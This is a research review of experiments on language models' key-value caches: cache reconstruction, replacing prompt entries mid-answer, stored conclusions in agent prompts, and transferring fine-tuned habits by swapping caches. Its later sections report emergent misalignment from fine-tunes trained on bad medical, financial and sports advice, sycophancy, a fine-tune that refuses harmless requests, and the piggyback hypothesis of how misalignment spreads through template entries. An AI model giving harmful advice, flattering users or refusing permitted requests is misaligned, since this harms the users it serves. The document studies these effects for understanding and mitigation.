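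In a test with prompts of about 32,000 tokens, Li and colleagues measured a median wait of 6.3 seconds for the first new token when Llama-3.1-8B rebuilt its cache from these vectors, compared with 0.13 seconds when it had kept the cache. Qasim and colleagues reported that recomputing keys and values can be up to five times faster than reading them from memory, but they timed only the final multiplication, with the layer's input vector already available.

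A vector from a middle layer would shorten the rebuild, but it does not directly give the keys and values of the layers below it. Suppose a layer turns a number $x$ into $x + f(x)$, with $f(1) = 4$ and $f(3) = 2$. Both inputs give 5. If the layer's key is $2x$, the key was either 2 or 6, and the output alone doesn't determine which. Undoing the addition requires knowing $f(x)$, which depends on the unknown $x$. Li and colleagues therefore require that the lowest stored vector lie at or below the lowest layer the system has to restore. To restore layers above a stored vector, the system must run the layers in between. When they skipped this step and used the stored vector directly, the results contained errors in all 34 tests.

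Future tokens need the lower-layer entries because they read keys and values at every layer. Storing the input to every layer would make replay unnecessary, but in many current models this takes more memory than the cache. In Llama-3.1-8B it would take 256 KB per token, twice the size of the cache, which is smaller because groups of query heads share keys and values.

The lower entries may still be recoverable from a middle layer by first recovering the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts have probability zero, over the random initial weights, of giving the same last-token vector. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. They also give an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the vectors of all its tokens at one layer. It tries candidates for the first token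 until one reproduces the first vector, then does the same for each later token. One could then rerun the model on the recovered prompt to obtain every key and value. In principle the last token's vector alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also treats efficient computation as the difficult part.

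### Extra information and separate access

Even if everything in the cache can be computed from the residual vectors of all tokens, the cache can still provide separate access to that information. A later token can read an earlier token's entry directly, even if its own vector contains little of that information.

*When Hidden States Drift* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this distinction in a study of speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and a larger model checks them. The draft model usually receives residual vectors from the larger model, but Liu and colleagues let it read the larger model's cache instead. They acknowledge that keys and values come from residual vectors, but argue that attention gives the current token only a weighted mixture of the stored values, with weights suited to predicting the next token. In their illustrative example,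 an earlier token gets a weight of 0.01 at one step and 0.65 at the next. The first mixture contains very little of that token's value, but the cache still holds all of it.

In experiments with Qwen3-8B, draft models that read the cache performed better at later positions, though overall speed improved only marginally. They also performed substantially better than draft models that derived keys and values from residual vectors through a learned projection. These results are evidence that access to the cache matters in practice, but they come from small draft models with limited training, and the experiments did not test steering.

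With these weights, an experimenter could cancel the earlier token's contribution at the first step by subtracting $0.01v$ from the head's output, where $v$ is the token's value. At the next step, the token would still contribute $0.65v$ to the head's output.

The residual vectors of all $t$ tokens at the input of layer $\ell$ are $X^{\ell} = (x_1^{\ell}, \dots, x_t^{\ell})$. Qasim and colleagues show that $X^{\ell}$ determines all the keys and values at that layer. The Canberra patch replaced all of $X^{\ell}$, whereas a current-token edit changes only $x_t^{\ell}$. Such an edit leaves the earlier tokens' vectors unchanged, so the cache entries they determine stay fixed. The redundancy result is therefore compatible with the steering limit and explains it.

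Edits also make the cache less redundant, because the text alone no longer determines it. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector to "is" at layer 2 while the model processes "The sky is". If the model recomputes everything from the text at each step, the edit disappears unless the experimenter repeats it. KV-Direct would also lose the edit if it rebuilt the cache entries from the first layer's inputs.

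### Replacing the prompt's cache during an answer

Reconstruction shows where cache entries come from, but measuring how much a model depends on them requires changing them. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) replaced the vectors of earlier tokens at one layer with random ones, in four models and on four tasks. This often had little effect on performance in the top 30–50% of layers, but could reduce it to chance in lower layers. They interpret this as a sign that models first gather information from earlier tokens and then mostly process it within the current one.

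Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, varied both the layer and the time of the replacement. The model processes the prompt normally and generates some number of tokens. The researchers then overwrite the prompt's keys and values from a chosen layer upward, leaving the entries for the generated tokens unchanged, and the model continues from the altered cache. They tried every third layer as the starting point and replaced the entries after 0 to 200 decoding steps, in increments of five.

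They compared two main replacements. One sets the keys and values to zero. The other takes them from a neutral prompt of the same length, with the same chat template (the fixed markers around a user's message) but only the filler token "a" repeated as the message. They tested 100 problems each from GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MBPP and HumanEval (both Python tasks). Without any replacement, the models solved the following percentages of the problems.

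| Model | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90 | 71 | 79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95 | 71 | 77 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 87 | 78 | 71 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 81 | 59 | 59 |

Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. Replacing its cache entries from layer 30 upward with neutral ones right after prefill left its GSM8K accuracy at 88%, while replacing them with zeros reduced it to 48%. Using zeros from layer 27 upward, also right after prefill, reduced accuracy to 1%. Using neutral entries from layer 27 upward after the model had generated 25 tokens gave 87% accuracy. From layer 33 upward, either replacement barely changed accuracy.

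Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues then recorded how many tokens each of the four models had to generate before the replacement to reach 75% of its normal accuracy. On GSM8K, that is an accuracy of about 61% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 65% for Gemma-3-4B-IT. Neutral entries always required fewer tokens than zeros, and in roughly the top six layers neutral entries required none. The threshold is lenient because a model can reach it and still fail a quarter of the problems it would otherwise have solved.

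Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues conclude that in the upper layers a model needs the form of the prompt but not its content. The result with neutral entries supports the part about content, at least for the top few layers. The comparison with zeros is harder to interpret, because a token with a zero key still receives attention. Its score is 0, so its unnormalized weight is $e^0 = 1$. If a head has 100 zeroed prompt entries and 10 generated entries with a score of 2, the zeros receive $100/(100 + 10e^2)$, or about 57%, of the attention and add nothing to its output. Zeroing also disturbs the tendency of real heads to put much of their weight on the first few tokens. The zeroed model often got stuck repeating a word, such as "dog" in a problem about dog grooming, which suggests that the replacement damaged the computation in general. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues do not separate the effects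 of the template's markers from those of length and position.

With neutral entries the errors were more specific. One problem was to find the price of a $100 service after a 30% discount. When the replacement began at layer 27, right after prefill, Qwen3-4B took off 10% and answered 90. In another problem it changed the characters' names. It still did roughly the right kind of arithmetic, but it had lost details that the replaced entries must have helped to supply.

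They also replaced the prompt's entries with those of a different task. In one case, they prompted Qwen3-4B to sort points by distance from the origin using merge sort. After 15 tokens, they replaced the prompt's entries from layer 12 upward with those of a prompt about sorting email addresses by domain using bubble sort. The model kept the original function name, which it had probably written already, but then wrote a bubble sort that parsed email addresses. When neutral entries were used in the same layers, a model prompted to sort file sizes with merge sort called Python's built-in sorting function instead. Its code passed all five tests but did not use merge sort. In both cases the text up to the replacement was the same as in an ordinary run, so the change in the cache alone caused the change in behavior.

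### When the prompt's entries stop being needed

How long a model needs the original cache entries depends on the layer. The top six layers of Qwen3-4B hardly need them after prefill, and the top nine need them for about the first 25 tokens of a GSM8K answer. Recoveries from later replacements are much weaker evidence that the model no longer needs the entries. When zeros replaced the entries from layer 27 upward, accuracy returned to 87% only if the replacement came around step 170. But the median answer was 147 tokens long, so more than half of the answers had already ended by then.

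These results don't show that the model no longer needed the prompt. When the replacement starts at layer 30, layers 0 to 29 still hold the original entries, and every new token can read the problem there. *Random Attention* (2026), a study of which cache entries to delete during long reasoning, reports that losing the prompt was catastrophic, while deleting random parts of the model's own reasoning was not. SnapKV, an existing deletion method, gained up to 22.5 points on a set of difficult science questions when it had to keep the whole prompt. This is probably because the prompt appears only once, while a long chain of reasoning tends to repeat the information it depends on.

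After a replacement partway through an answer, the task information could be in any of three places. The lower layers of the prompt's cache still contain it. The answer may repeat it, as when a model copies the numbers from a word problem into its first line. The cache entries of the generated tokens may contain details or conclusions that the model drew from the prompt but did not write down. The experiment leaves all three available, so it cannot measure how much each contributes.

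A further control could separate the effect of the written answer from that of its cache entries. After the replacement, the experimenter would keep the text generated so far but recompute its keys and values with the neutral entries in place. If accuracy stayed the same, the text and the lower layers would be enough to maintain it. If accuracy fell, the original entries of the generated tokens must have held information that the text did not.

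## An order's status and the conclusion stored after it

A token's cache entries can hold a conclusion that the text never states. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) looked for such conclusions in a prompt for an agent that must decide whether to cancel a customer's order. A rule in the prompt allows cancellation only while the order's status is "pending", so if the status changes to "shipped", the agent should refuse instead of cancelling. Suppose a system has already cached the prompt when the status changes. The update that takes the least computation would replace only the status field's keys and values and reuse everything else. Li found that after this update the model still acts on the old status.

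### Four versions of the cache

Li printed one prompt in full, a variant that uses an account role instead of an order status. The role, either a verified administrator or a suspended user, comes near the top, followed by a rule on what the agent may do for each role, thirty irrelevant rules, a list of tools, a customer's refund request and an instruction to choose the next tool call. The role takes up two of the prompt's tokens, which number about 958.

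Li compared four caches that are identical before the field. The table shows them for the order example, with the scores for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Cache | Entries of the status field | Entries after the field | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | from "pending" | from "pending" | 0 by definition |
| Field only | from "shipped" | from "pending" | −0.028 |
| Full downstream | from "shipped" | recomputed with "shipped" | 1.0 |
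| Oracle | from "shipped" | from a clean prefill with "shipped" | 1 by definition |

Recovery is the fraction of the oracle's change in decision that a cache reproduces. Write $m$ for the model's preference for the new action over the old one, such as the difference between their logits. Then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m - m_{\text{stale}}}{m_{\text{oracle}} - m_{\text{stale}}}$$

If the stale cache gives −4 and the oracle gives 6, a cache that gives 1 has a recovery of 0.5. The score can be slightly below 0 or slightly above 1.

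Updating the field alone also recovered almost nothing in Gemma-2-9B (0.005), but a little in Mistral-7B (0.137). Li puts the field's share of the decision at under 1%, which doesn't fit the Mistral figure. The full-downstream score had to be about 1, because recomputing everything after the field with the new value in place gives the same keys and values as a clean prefill.

In the more informative reverse test, Li left the field and everything before it unchanged and replaced the later entries with those from a prompt that led to the opposite conclusion. The model's answer then matched the inserted conclusion, although the unchanged field still implied the original answer. Recovery toward the inserted conclusion was 0.99 in Qwen3-8B, 0.98 in Qwen3-4B and 1.02 in Llama-3.1-8B.

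Replacing the field's entries without a rerun leaves the later entries unchanged, and those matter far more to this decision than the field's own. Replacement entries at an earlier span can still change the answer if they are trained to do so. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained an adapter to produce replacement keys and values for an unwanted span, leaving all later entries as they were. One test put two conflicting numbers in a long text and asked for the second after erasing the first. With the trained entries, Qwen3-8B was almost always right at lengths from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Deleting the span's entries, or telling the model to ignore the span, either worked badly from the start or got worse quickly as the text grew. The adapter learned entries that compensate for what the later tokens had already taken from the span, which the ordinary entries for "shipped" do not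 do.

### A conclusion or a copy of the status

The later tokens might only carry a copy of the word "pending". To test this, Li kept the field the same and reversed the rule. The rule names one role for which the agent must escalate the request, and the agent performs the request for any other role. With a verified administrator in the field, the agent should escalate if the rule names that role and issue the refund if it names the suspended user. The two prompts differ in one token, inside the rule. Replacing that token's entries recovered between −0.007 and 0.007 of the change in decision, while replacing the entries after it recovered between 0.998 and 1.009. A copy of the field cannot explain this result, because the field never changed.

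The later tokens could still carry a copy of the changed word in the rule, but other results make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Two roles and two rule words give four prompts, and neither the role nor the rule word alone determines the right action. A linear probe could still recover the conclusion from a single delimiter, a punctuation mark or similar token that separates parts of the prompt.

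Li also found some causal evidence. With the field values balanced, Li averaged the delimiter's residual vectors under each of the two conclusions and used the difference between the averages as a direction. Moving the delimiter's vector along this direction recovered 0.22 to 0.23 of the decision in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. It recovered 0.10 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.07 in Mistral-7B and close to zero in Qwen3-8B. The evidence that the model stores a conclusion and uses it is therefore fairly good for Llama and weaker for the others.

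To see how widely the information was spread, Li transplanted later positions one at a time, ranked them by effect, and then transplanted the top eight together. Li also transplanted eight random positions from the same stretch of the prompt for comparison.

| Model | Top eight positions | Eight random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.005 |
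| Gemma-2-9B | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 0.53 |

In the Qwen and Llama models, a few positions carry most of the effect. Li tested Gemma and Mistral on a different task, with a choice between "cancel" and "deny", and eight random positions recovered about half of the effect. The information in these two models seems to be spread over many tokens. A selected set of positions would have done better than a random one.

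The conclusion also appears at the delimiter in lower layers than the final answer does at the decision token. In the Qwen and Llama models, the probe could read the conclusion at 31% to 39% of the model's depth. Passing the decision token's vector directly through the unembedding matrix at each layer did not yield the final answer until 73% to 77%, a gap Li puts at about twelve layers. The conclusion must be present at the delimiter in an earlier layer for the decision token to fetch it through attention. However, a trained probe may detect a conclusion long before the unembedding matrix can, so some of the gap may come from the difference in method.

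### The components that write and read it

Li then looked for the components that write the conclusion at the delimiter, using twelve instances of the task per model. Li took the difference between the delimiter's residual vectors under the two conclusions and measured how much of it came from attention blocks and how much from MLPs. Attention contributed about 60% in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, 82% to 92% in Gemma-2-9B, and roughly half in the other two models. No small group of heads accounted for attention's share. Patching the strongest writing heads at one delimiter recovered only 0.08 to 0.28 of the decision, partly because the model writes the same information at many delimiters.

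Reading is much more concentrated. Li patched the outputs of individual heads at the decision token, ranked the heads, and patched the best ones together. In Llama-3.1-8B, one head recovered 0.19 of the decision, three 0.45, five 0.59, eight 0.70 and twelve 0.78. The top twelve recovered 0.77 in Qwen3-8B, 0.72 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.82 in Mistral-7B. Twelve random heads recovered about zero in all four models. The strongest reading heads are in late layers. The best one in Llama is in layer 26 and puts 46% of its attention on the delimiters.

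Li also replaced cache entries with those from a prompt with the opposite conclusion. Replacing only the influential later tokens moved the decision 68% to 82% of the way toward the opposite decision, and replacing only the other later tokens moved it 18% to 32%. Li concludes that the influential tokens alone govern the decision, but on these figures up to a third of the effect comes from the other tokens.

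The reading heads operate while the model processes the decision token, so patching their outputs is a current-token edit. It might therefore change the decision without changing the stored conclusion. As with the fixed memory in the two-number system, a later token could then attend to the same entries and retrieve the old conclusion. Li did not test this or try steering vectors on the task.

### Lookup and written reasoning

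The field's own entries matter more when the answer is nearly a copy of the field. Updating the field alone recovered 0.25 to 0.63 when the question only asked for an attribute stated in the prompt. It recovered almost nothing when the answer required combining two facts (−0.012 to 0.006) or when a rule was phrased as ordinary conversation (−0.012 to 0.054). This makes sense because copying a word requires only one lookup, which leaves less to compute in advance at later tokens.

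Llama-3.1-70B was another exception. Li computed the cache for a block of user information separately and inserted it shortly before the question. Updating a field inside the block recovered 0.55 of the decision. Also recomputing the sixteen most influential later tokens raised this to 0.84, and recomputing all the later tokens raised it to 0.94. Li treats this as the same mechanism, but here the field's own entries account for more than half of the effect.

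Written reasoning makes a larger difference. On Qwen3-8B, updating only the field always produced the right decision when the model reasoned in writing first, and never when it answered directly. Each reasoning token can attend to the updated field, and once the model has written down the new value, it can apply the rule again. In one recorded run, the model wrote 926 tokens of reasoning with the updated field, compared with 249 after a clean prefill. While answering, it redid much of the work that the update had saved during prefill.

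When the whole cache was stale, including the field's entries, the model still treated the user as verified after reasoning for 269 tokens. So reasoning helps only if the new value is somewhere in the cache. It also helps some models less than others. On Llama-3.1-8B, a field update with reasoning was significantly less reliable than a written correction.

### Appending a correction

The written correction is a line near the end of the prompt that states that the role has changed, gives the new value and adds that it overrides any earlier one. The model processes this line and the instruction after it, leaving all the old entries unchanged. The correction's tokens can attend to the rule, so their entries may contain the new conclusion as well as the new value. The decision token then attends to both the new entries and the old ones. This is the write path described earlier, with new entries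 that receive enough attention to outweigh the old ones.

Li compared several updates on eight decisions with Qwen3-8B, which answered directly.

| Update | Correct decisions | Share of the prompt recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Field only | 0% | 0.6% |
| Tokens whose keys and values changed most | 13% | 14.5% |
| Appended correction | 100% | 12.0% |
| Full prefill | 100% | 100% |

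The tokens whose entries changed most were evidently not the ones that most affected the decision. Li also tried recomputing the field together with the later tokens that had the largest causal effect. Recomputing about four of these was enough for Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-4B needed more than 64, so this isn't a reliable fix.

The wording of the correction mattered little as long as it contained the new value. Stating the value alone worked about as well as an explicit override. Telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and reevaluate the case worked less well, and the probability of the correct action fell to 0.81.

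Li also tested accumulated corrections by changing a field back and forth for 28 turns, appending a correction each time without recomputing old entries. The resulting decisions matched those from a full prefill of the same text 79% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, and agreement did not decline steadily over the turns. The decisions were difficult, and even the full prefill was right only 52% to 82% of the time.

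Appending is also the usual practice in agent systems. *Callo* (2026), a paper on serving requests whose prompts have been edited, attributes this to the computation needed to reprocess everything that follows an edit in the prompt.

A correction is still just one more piece of text competing for attention. *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (Cai and Cai, 2026) found that appended corrections also pulled answers about the past toward the new value. Accuracy on the current value fell from 100% to 55% with some natural wordings, while a fixed format kept it at 98% or more. Even an irrelevant sentence of the same length lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points.

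### Hiding the old record

A system can also hide an outdated record instead of correcting it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, had models read a history with an old record and a later update. They then blocked all attention to the old record's positions while the models read the question and answered. If the fact were stored only at those positions, hiding them would have the same effect as omitting the record from the history.

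The experiment used 600 cases from MQuAKE, a set of questions that require several facts. In one history, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, while Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then names Stanton as the creator, which changes the employer of the character's creator from Dark Horse Comics to Pixar. Hiding the old creator record leaves both company names visible.

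Zhou and colleagues compared hiding the record with two other operations. One kept the record hidden and recomputed all later entries without it, at the same positions. The other deleted the hidden entries and moved the later ones up to close the gap, without recomputing their content. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Question about | Record hidden | Later entries recomputed | Later entries moved |
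|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | the past | 74.0 | 32.7 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | the past | 80.2 | 60.3 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | the past | 82.3 | 44.8 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | the present | 86.3 | 93.7 | 84.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | the present | 66.3 | 69.7 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | the present | 84.2 | 95.7 | 82.5 |

The model cannot read the old record in any of the three columns, and moving entries had little effect. The drop on questions about the past must therefore come from recomputing the later entries, which the model had first computed while it could still read the old record. The original entries helped the model answer questions about the past and, at least in the Qwen models, interfered with its answers about the present.

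The later entries mostly preserved the connection between facts. In 80 of the 600 cases, the old answer appeared only in the hidden records. In those cases, hiding the records reduced correct answers about the past from 54% to 6% in Qwen3-4B, from 93% to 25% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 95% to 11% in Qwen3-32B. So hiding a name usually removed it if no other copy existed. The later entries were useful mainly when the old answer was still visible and the model had to identify which of the visible names belonged to the earlier version. When Zhou and colleagues deleted the records and recomputed the cache, Qwen3-4B answered 41% of the questions about the past with the current answer, compared with 10% when they only hid the records.

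Hiding a whole record can also remove information the model still needs. In another task, an early record gives a duration of 12 hours, and a later one changes the number to 18 and refers back to the earlier unit. Hiding the whole early record made all eight models favor the new quantity over the old one more strongly, but six gave fewer complete answers because they left out the unit, gave a wrong one or failed to stop writing. Hiding only the number 12 preserved all 60 answers in every model.

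Even here, Qwen3-32B gave 36 complete answers out of 60 with the record hidden, but only 3 after deletion and recomputation, so the later entries must have contained some information about the unit. In a third task, with long lists of numbered facts, Gemma 4 26B-A4B still quoted the number, subject and old value of hidden records in 96 of 373 answers, and only recomputing the cache stopped this.

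### What synthetic decisions can establish

A few controlled prompts can refute the assumption that changing a fact's own cache entries changes the behavior that depends on it, but they can't show how often models store conclusions in ordinary use. Each of Li's decisions has two possible outcomes and depends on one field among much filler, and the prompt states the task before the model answers. The tokens after the field include the customer's request and the final instruction. Some of the most influential positions are in that instruction, by which point the prompt has already specified what to decide. Others are at the end of the rule, before the request, and are better evidence that the model formed a conclusion in advance.

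Cai and Cai tested whether a model stores a conclusion before it knows the question. One statement in their prompts sets register S to online or offline, and a later one says only that register M mirrors S. After prefill, they removed the first statement's cache entries, kept the second's, and asked about M. They compared pairs of prompts that differed only in the removed value. That value affected Qwen3-8B's answers in 99 pairs, and the answers followed it in all 99. In a replication, the removed value affected the answers in 131 of 256 pairs.

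The model therefore stored a simple state before anyone asked for it. But when the answer had to be derived, for instance by comparing a reading with a threshold, Cai and Cai found that the model recovered it no better than chance unless the prompt had told it to work out the verdict at that point. The model never recovered a three-digit number in 192 attempts. These results limit how far Li's account of conclusions written in advance applies, although the tests differ because Cai and Cai removed most of the prompt's entries, while Li kept them all.

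In realistic text, ordinary copies of the answer may matter more than hidden storage of it. Cai and Cai examined 247 runs in which a model used tools to answer questions. When they removed the tool output where the answer first appeared, the model still favored the right answer in 242 runs. The answer also appeared elsewhere in the text in 232 of the 247 runs. In long real conversations, later remarks that did not state the answer carried no detectable trace of it.

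Li's finding about influential positions has some support outside such short prompts. In *PatchKV*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced passages in the middle of long contexts and compared the old entries of the unchanged text after them with freshly computed ones. The stored values differed most just after the edit and became nearly identical far from it. Yet when a few distant blocks that received a lot of attention were recomputed, 10 to 14 percentage points more of the continuations were identical to those from a full recomputation, while recomputing the same number of random blocks gave no consistent gain. This held for Qwen3-32B, GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, but the test cannot show whether those blocks contained conclusions or just details that the answer needed.

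## Fine-tuned habits that move with the prompt's cache

The experiments so far compared caches that one model computed from different prompts. Fine-tuning, or further training on a set of examples, produces a second model that computes a different cache from the same prompt. If that model has picked up a habit, such as always answering in German, an experimenter can give its cache to the original model and see whether the habit comes with it. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, tried this with 12 habits and skills and found that the habits mostly moved with the cache but the skills mostly did not.

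### Exchanging caches between a model and its fine-tune

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in a model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

Suppose $W_0$ is a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix. Then $B$ is $4{,}096 \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times 4{,}096$, where $r$ is the rank of the update and limits how many independent directions it can affect. At $r = 32$, $B$ and $A$ together hold about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$.

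Loos and Eberle added rank-32 updates to all the linear layers, including those that compute keys and values. The fine-tune and the original model therefore store different cache entries for the same prompt, though they share a tokenizer, a chat template and a cache layout. Loos and Eberle call the original the base model, although all of their base models were already instruction-tuned.

Giving the fine-tune's cache to the base model tests sufficiency, which is whether the cache alone produces the behavior in a model that never learned it. The reverse swap tests reliance, which is whether the fine-tune loses the behavior when given the base model's cache. A fine-tune's cache could be sufficient even though the fine-tune doesn't rely on it, if the fine-tune's weights can also produce the behavior without that cache.

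Loos and Eberle replaced three different amounts of the cache. In the table, the source model supplies the cache and the target model writes the answer.

| Level | Entries from the source | What the target computes for later tokens to read |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt minus one | all prompt tokens except the last | entries for the last prompt token and the answer |
| Prompt | all prompt tokens | entries for the answer |
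| All | the prompt and every answer token | nothing |

At every level, the target's weights generate the answer. Even at the "prompt" level, the target itself processes the last prompt token to generate the first answer token, and the source's entries for that prompt token replace the target's only afterwards. The probabilities for the first answer token are therefore the same at "prompt minus one" and "prompt", and any difference between these two levels comes from the stored keys and values of the last prompt token.

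### Twelve tasks in three classes

The tasks fall into response conventions, behavioral dispositions and task capabilities.

| Class | What the fine-tune learns | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | to answer in German | 3,000 |
| Convention | to write without capital letters | 3,000 |
| Convention | to refuse harmless requests | 3,000 |
| Convention | to reason step by step when told to give only a number | 4,000 |
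| Disposition | bad medical advice | 7,000 |
| Disposition | risky financial advice | 6,000 |
| Disposition | reckless advice on extreme sports | 6,000 |
| Disposition | to agree with a user's claims about geography, true or false | 7,000 |
| Capability | to turn shipping records into JSON, a structured data format, in a house style | 6,000 |
| Capability | to parse requests into trees of intents and details | 15,700 |
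| Capability | to transcribe Georgian words into phonetic symbols | 8,000 |
| Capability | to transcribe Hungarian words into phonetic symbols | 8,000 |

Training on any of the three kinds of bad advice produces emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) uses this term for cases where training on wrong answers in one narrow area makes a model misbehave in many others. Loos and Eberle therefore tested these fine-tunes on open-ended questions outside the training domain. They tested the agreeable fine-tune on false claims about subjects other than geography.

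The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B. Each task had 43 to 150 test prompts, and Loos and Eberle sampled 20 answers per prompt at temperature 0.7, so each rate was computed from 860 to 3,000 answers. They computed 95% intervals by resampling prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. They used another language model to score misalignment and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user), and fixed rules to score the rest. A JSON record passed only if every field was correct.

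### What moved and what stayed

Conventions moved most easily. On Qwen2.5, with adapters of rank 16 or more, the base model answered in German 94% to 99% of the time when it read the fine-tune's cache, even at the "prompt minus one" level. The main exception was writing in lowercase, which reached only about 48% on the same model and transferred only partially in the reverse exchange.

Dispositions also transferred with the cache, but usually more of it had to be replaced. The Qwen2.5 fine-tune trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and the base model never did. When the base model used the fine-tune's cache entries for every token, its rate rose to 4.8%, two thirds of the fine-tune's. Transferring sycophancy also required replacing more of the cache, in both directions.

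The fine-tuned models mostly lost these habits when they used the base model's cache entries for the prompt. In a comparison on Qwen2.5 and Llama, the conventions remained in 0% to 47% of answers, sycophancy in 9% to 24%, and misalignment in none. The fine-tuned Llama still reasoned step by step, but the base Llama already did so fairly often.

Capabilities mostly did not move with the cache. The fine-tune's cache never made the base model produce a correct JSON record or parse, even when the fine-tune was trained at ten times the usual learning rate (the size of each update to the weights). Phonetic transcription moved only partly. The fine-tunes mostly kept their skills when they read the base model's cache entries for the prompt. JSON extraction and parsing suffered only when the entries for the answer also came from the base model.

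Loos and Eberle combine the two tests into four categories.

| | The fine-tune relies on its cache | The fine-tune does not rely on its cache |
|---|---|---|
| Its cache is sufficient | The behavior is in the cache: German, refusal, lowercase, misalignment, sycophancy, step-by-step reasoning on the Qwen models | Cache and weights each suffice: step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
| Its cache is insufficient | The behavior needs cache and weights together: misalignment on the Qwen models at "prompt minus one" | The behavior is in the weights: JSON, parsing, Georgian and Hungarian transcription |

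The categories simplify the measurements. Lowercase counts as a behavior in the cache even though it moved only halfway on Qwen2.5, and misalignment appears twice because its category changes with a single token.

The split between habits and skills can be explained by what the base model can already do. It can write German if the prompt tells it to, so the cache only has to carry something equivalent to that instruction. The key names and codes of the JSON house style, however, appear only in the training data, and the parsing task requires 117 intents and 77 labels for details. The fine-tuned model can apply this knowledge from its weights as it writes, and nothing in training pushes it to store any of it in the prompt's cache entries. A cache can carry skills if it is trained to, and Loos and Eberle cite work in which trained keys and values matched fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Their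 own result therefore describes what an ordinary fine-tune stores in the cache. All-or-nothing scoring may also hide some partial transfer.

Exchanging caches could also make a habit disappear by damaging the text. Loos and Eberle had a judge grade fluency for the conventions and sycophancy, and mean scores stayed between 97 and 99 out of 100. They also searched all 12 tasks for repetition loops and found one serious problem, in parsing. When parsing fine-tunes read the base model's entries for every token, 17% of answers on Qwen2.5, 34% on Llama and 41% on Qwen3.5 degenerated into repeated labels or closing brackets. The loss of parsing in that condition is therefore partly a general breakdown of the output. A fine-tune may track its position in the parse tree using its own entries for the brackets it has already written.

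### A few tokens carry most of the shift

To find where in the prompt the habits sit, Loos and Eberle extended the source's share of the cache one token at a time. They held the text fixed by using answers that the source had written. For each number $k$ of replaced positions, they measured how far the target's next-token probabilities were from those of the ordinary base model ($D_B$) and the ordinary fine-tune ($D_F$), both as KL divergences averaged over the answer. The score is

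$$s(k) = \frac{D_B}{D_B + D_F}$$

The score is 0 when the target behaves exactly like the base model and 1 when it behaves exactly like the fine-tune. If $D_B = 0.3$ and $D_F = 0.1$, the score is 0.75. Distances of 3 and 1 give the same score, although the target is then far from both models. The score measures only relative distance, so it can't replace the measured rates.

On Qwen2.5, the score for German, lowercase, step-by-step reasoning and two of the misalignment tasks rose quickly during the system prompt, the standing instruction before the user's message. Much of the rise came at chat-template markers, the pieces of the name "Qwen" and the comma after it. The user's request added little. The template tokens between the request and the answer added more, especially the last one. They added a moderate amount for most conventions and a large amount for the dispositions, which fits the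 difference between the "prompt minus one" and "prompt" levels. The score stayed mostly flat over the answer, though it rose for sycophancy and fell for step-by-step reasoning.

These influential tokens were the same in every training example, while the requests varied. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can cause a model to store a behavior at positions that are always present, where every later token can attend to it. Li similarly found that conclusions about an order's status collected at a few delimiters, but the model computed those conclusions from the prompt, whereas the fine-tuned habit is the same whatever the user asks. The shared positions might also be influential for other reasons, since models tend to attend heavily to the first tokens and to template markers even without such training.

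### The piggyback hypothesis

In 2026, Zhao, Wu, Arora and colleagues proposed the piggyback hypothesis, a related account of emergent misalignment. As Loos and Eberle summarize it, misalignment learned in one domain reaches unrelated requests through the cache. Conversations on any subject share a template and often a system prompt, so a change in the cache entries for that shared text can affect them all. When the group replaced misaligned fine-tunes' entries for every position before the user's request with the base model's, the models became aligned again. The same replacement caused a fine-tune that had learned to answer tersely to write long answers. A training penalty that kept the keys and values at template positions close to the base model's also reduced the unwanted spread.

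Loos and Eberle's exchange supports this account and also shows the opposite effect, in which an unmodified model becomes misaligned. The end of the prompt also matters more in their results. On the Qwen models, the fine-tune's entries for every prompt token except the last were not enough to produce misalignment. This is consistent with the earlier replacement, which swapped the entries before the request. The fine-tune then processed the request and the closing template tokens while reading the new entries, so its own entries at the end of the prompt changed too.

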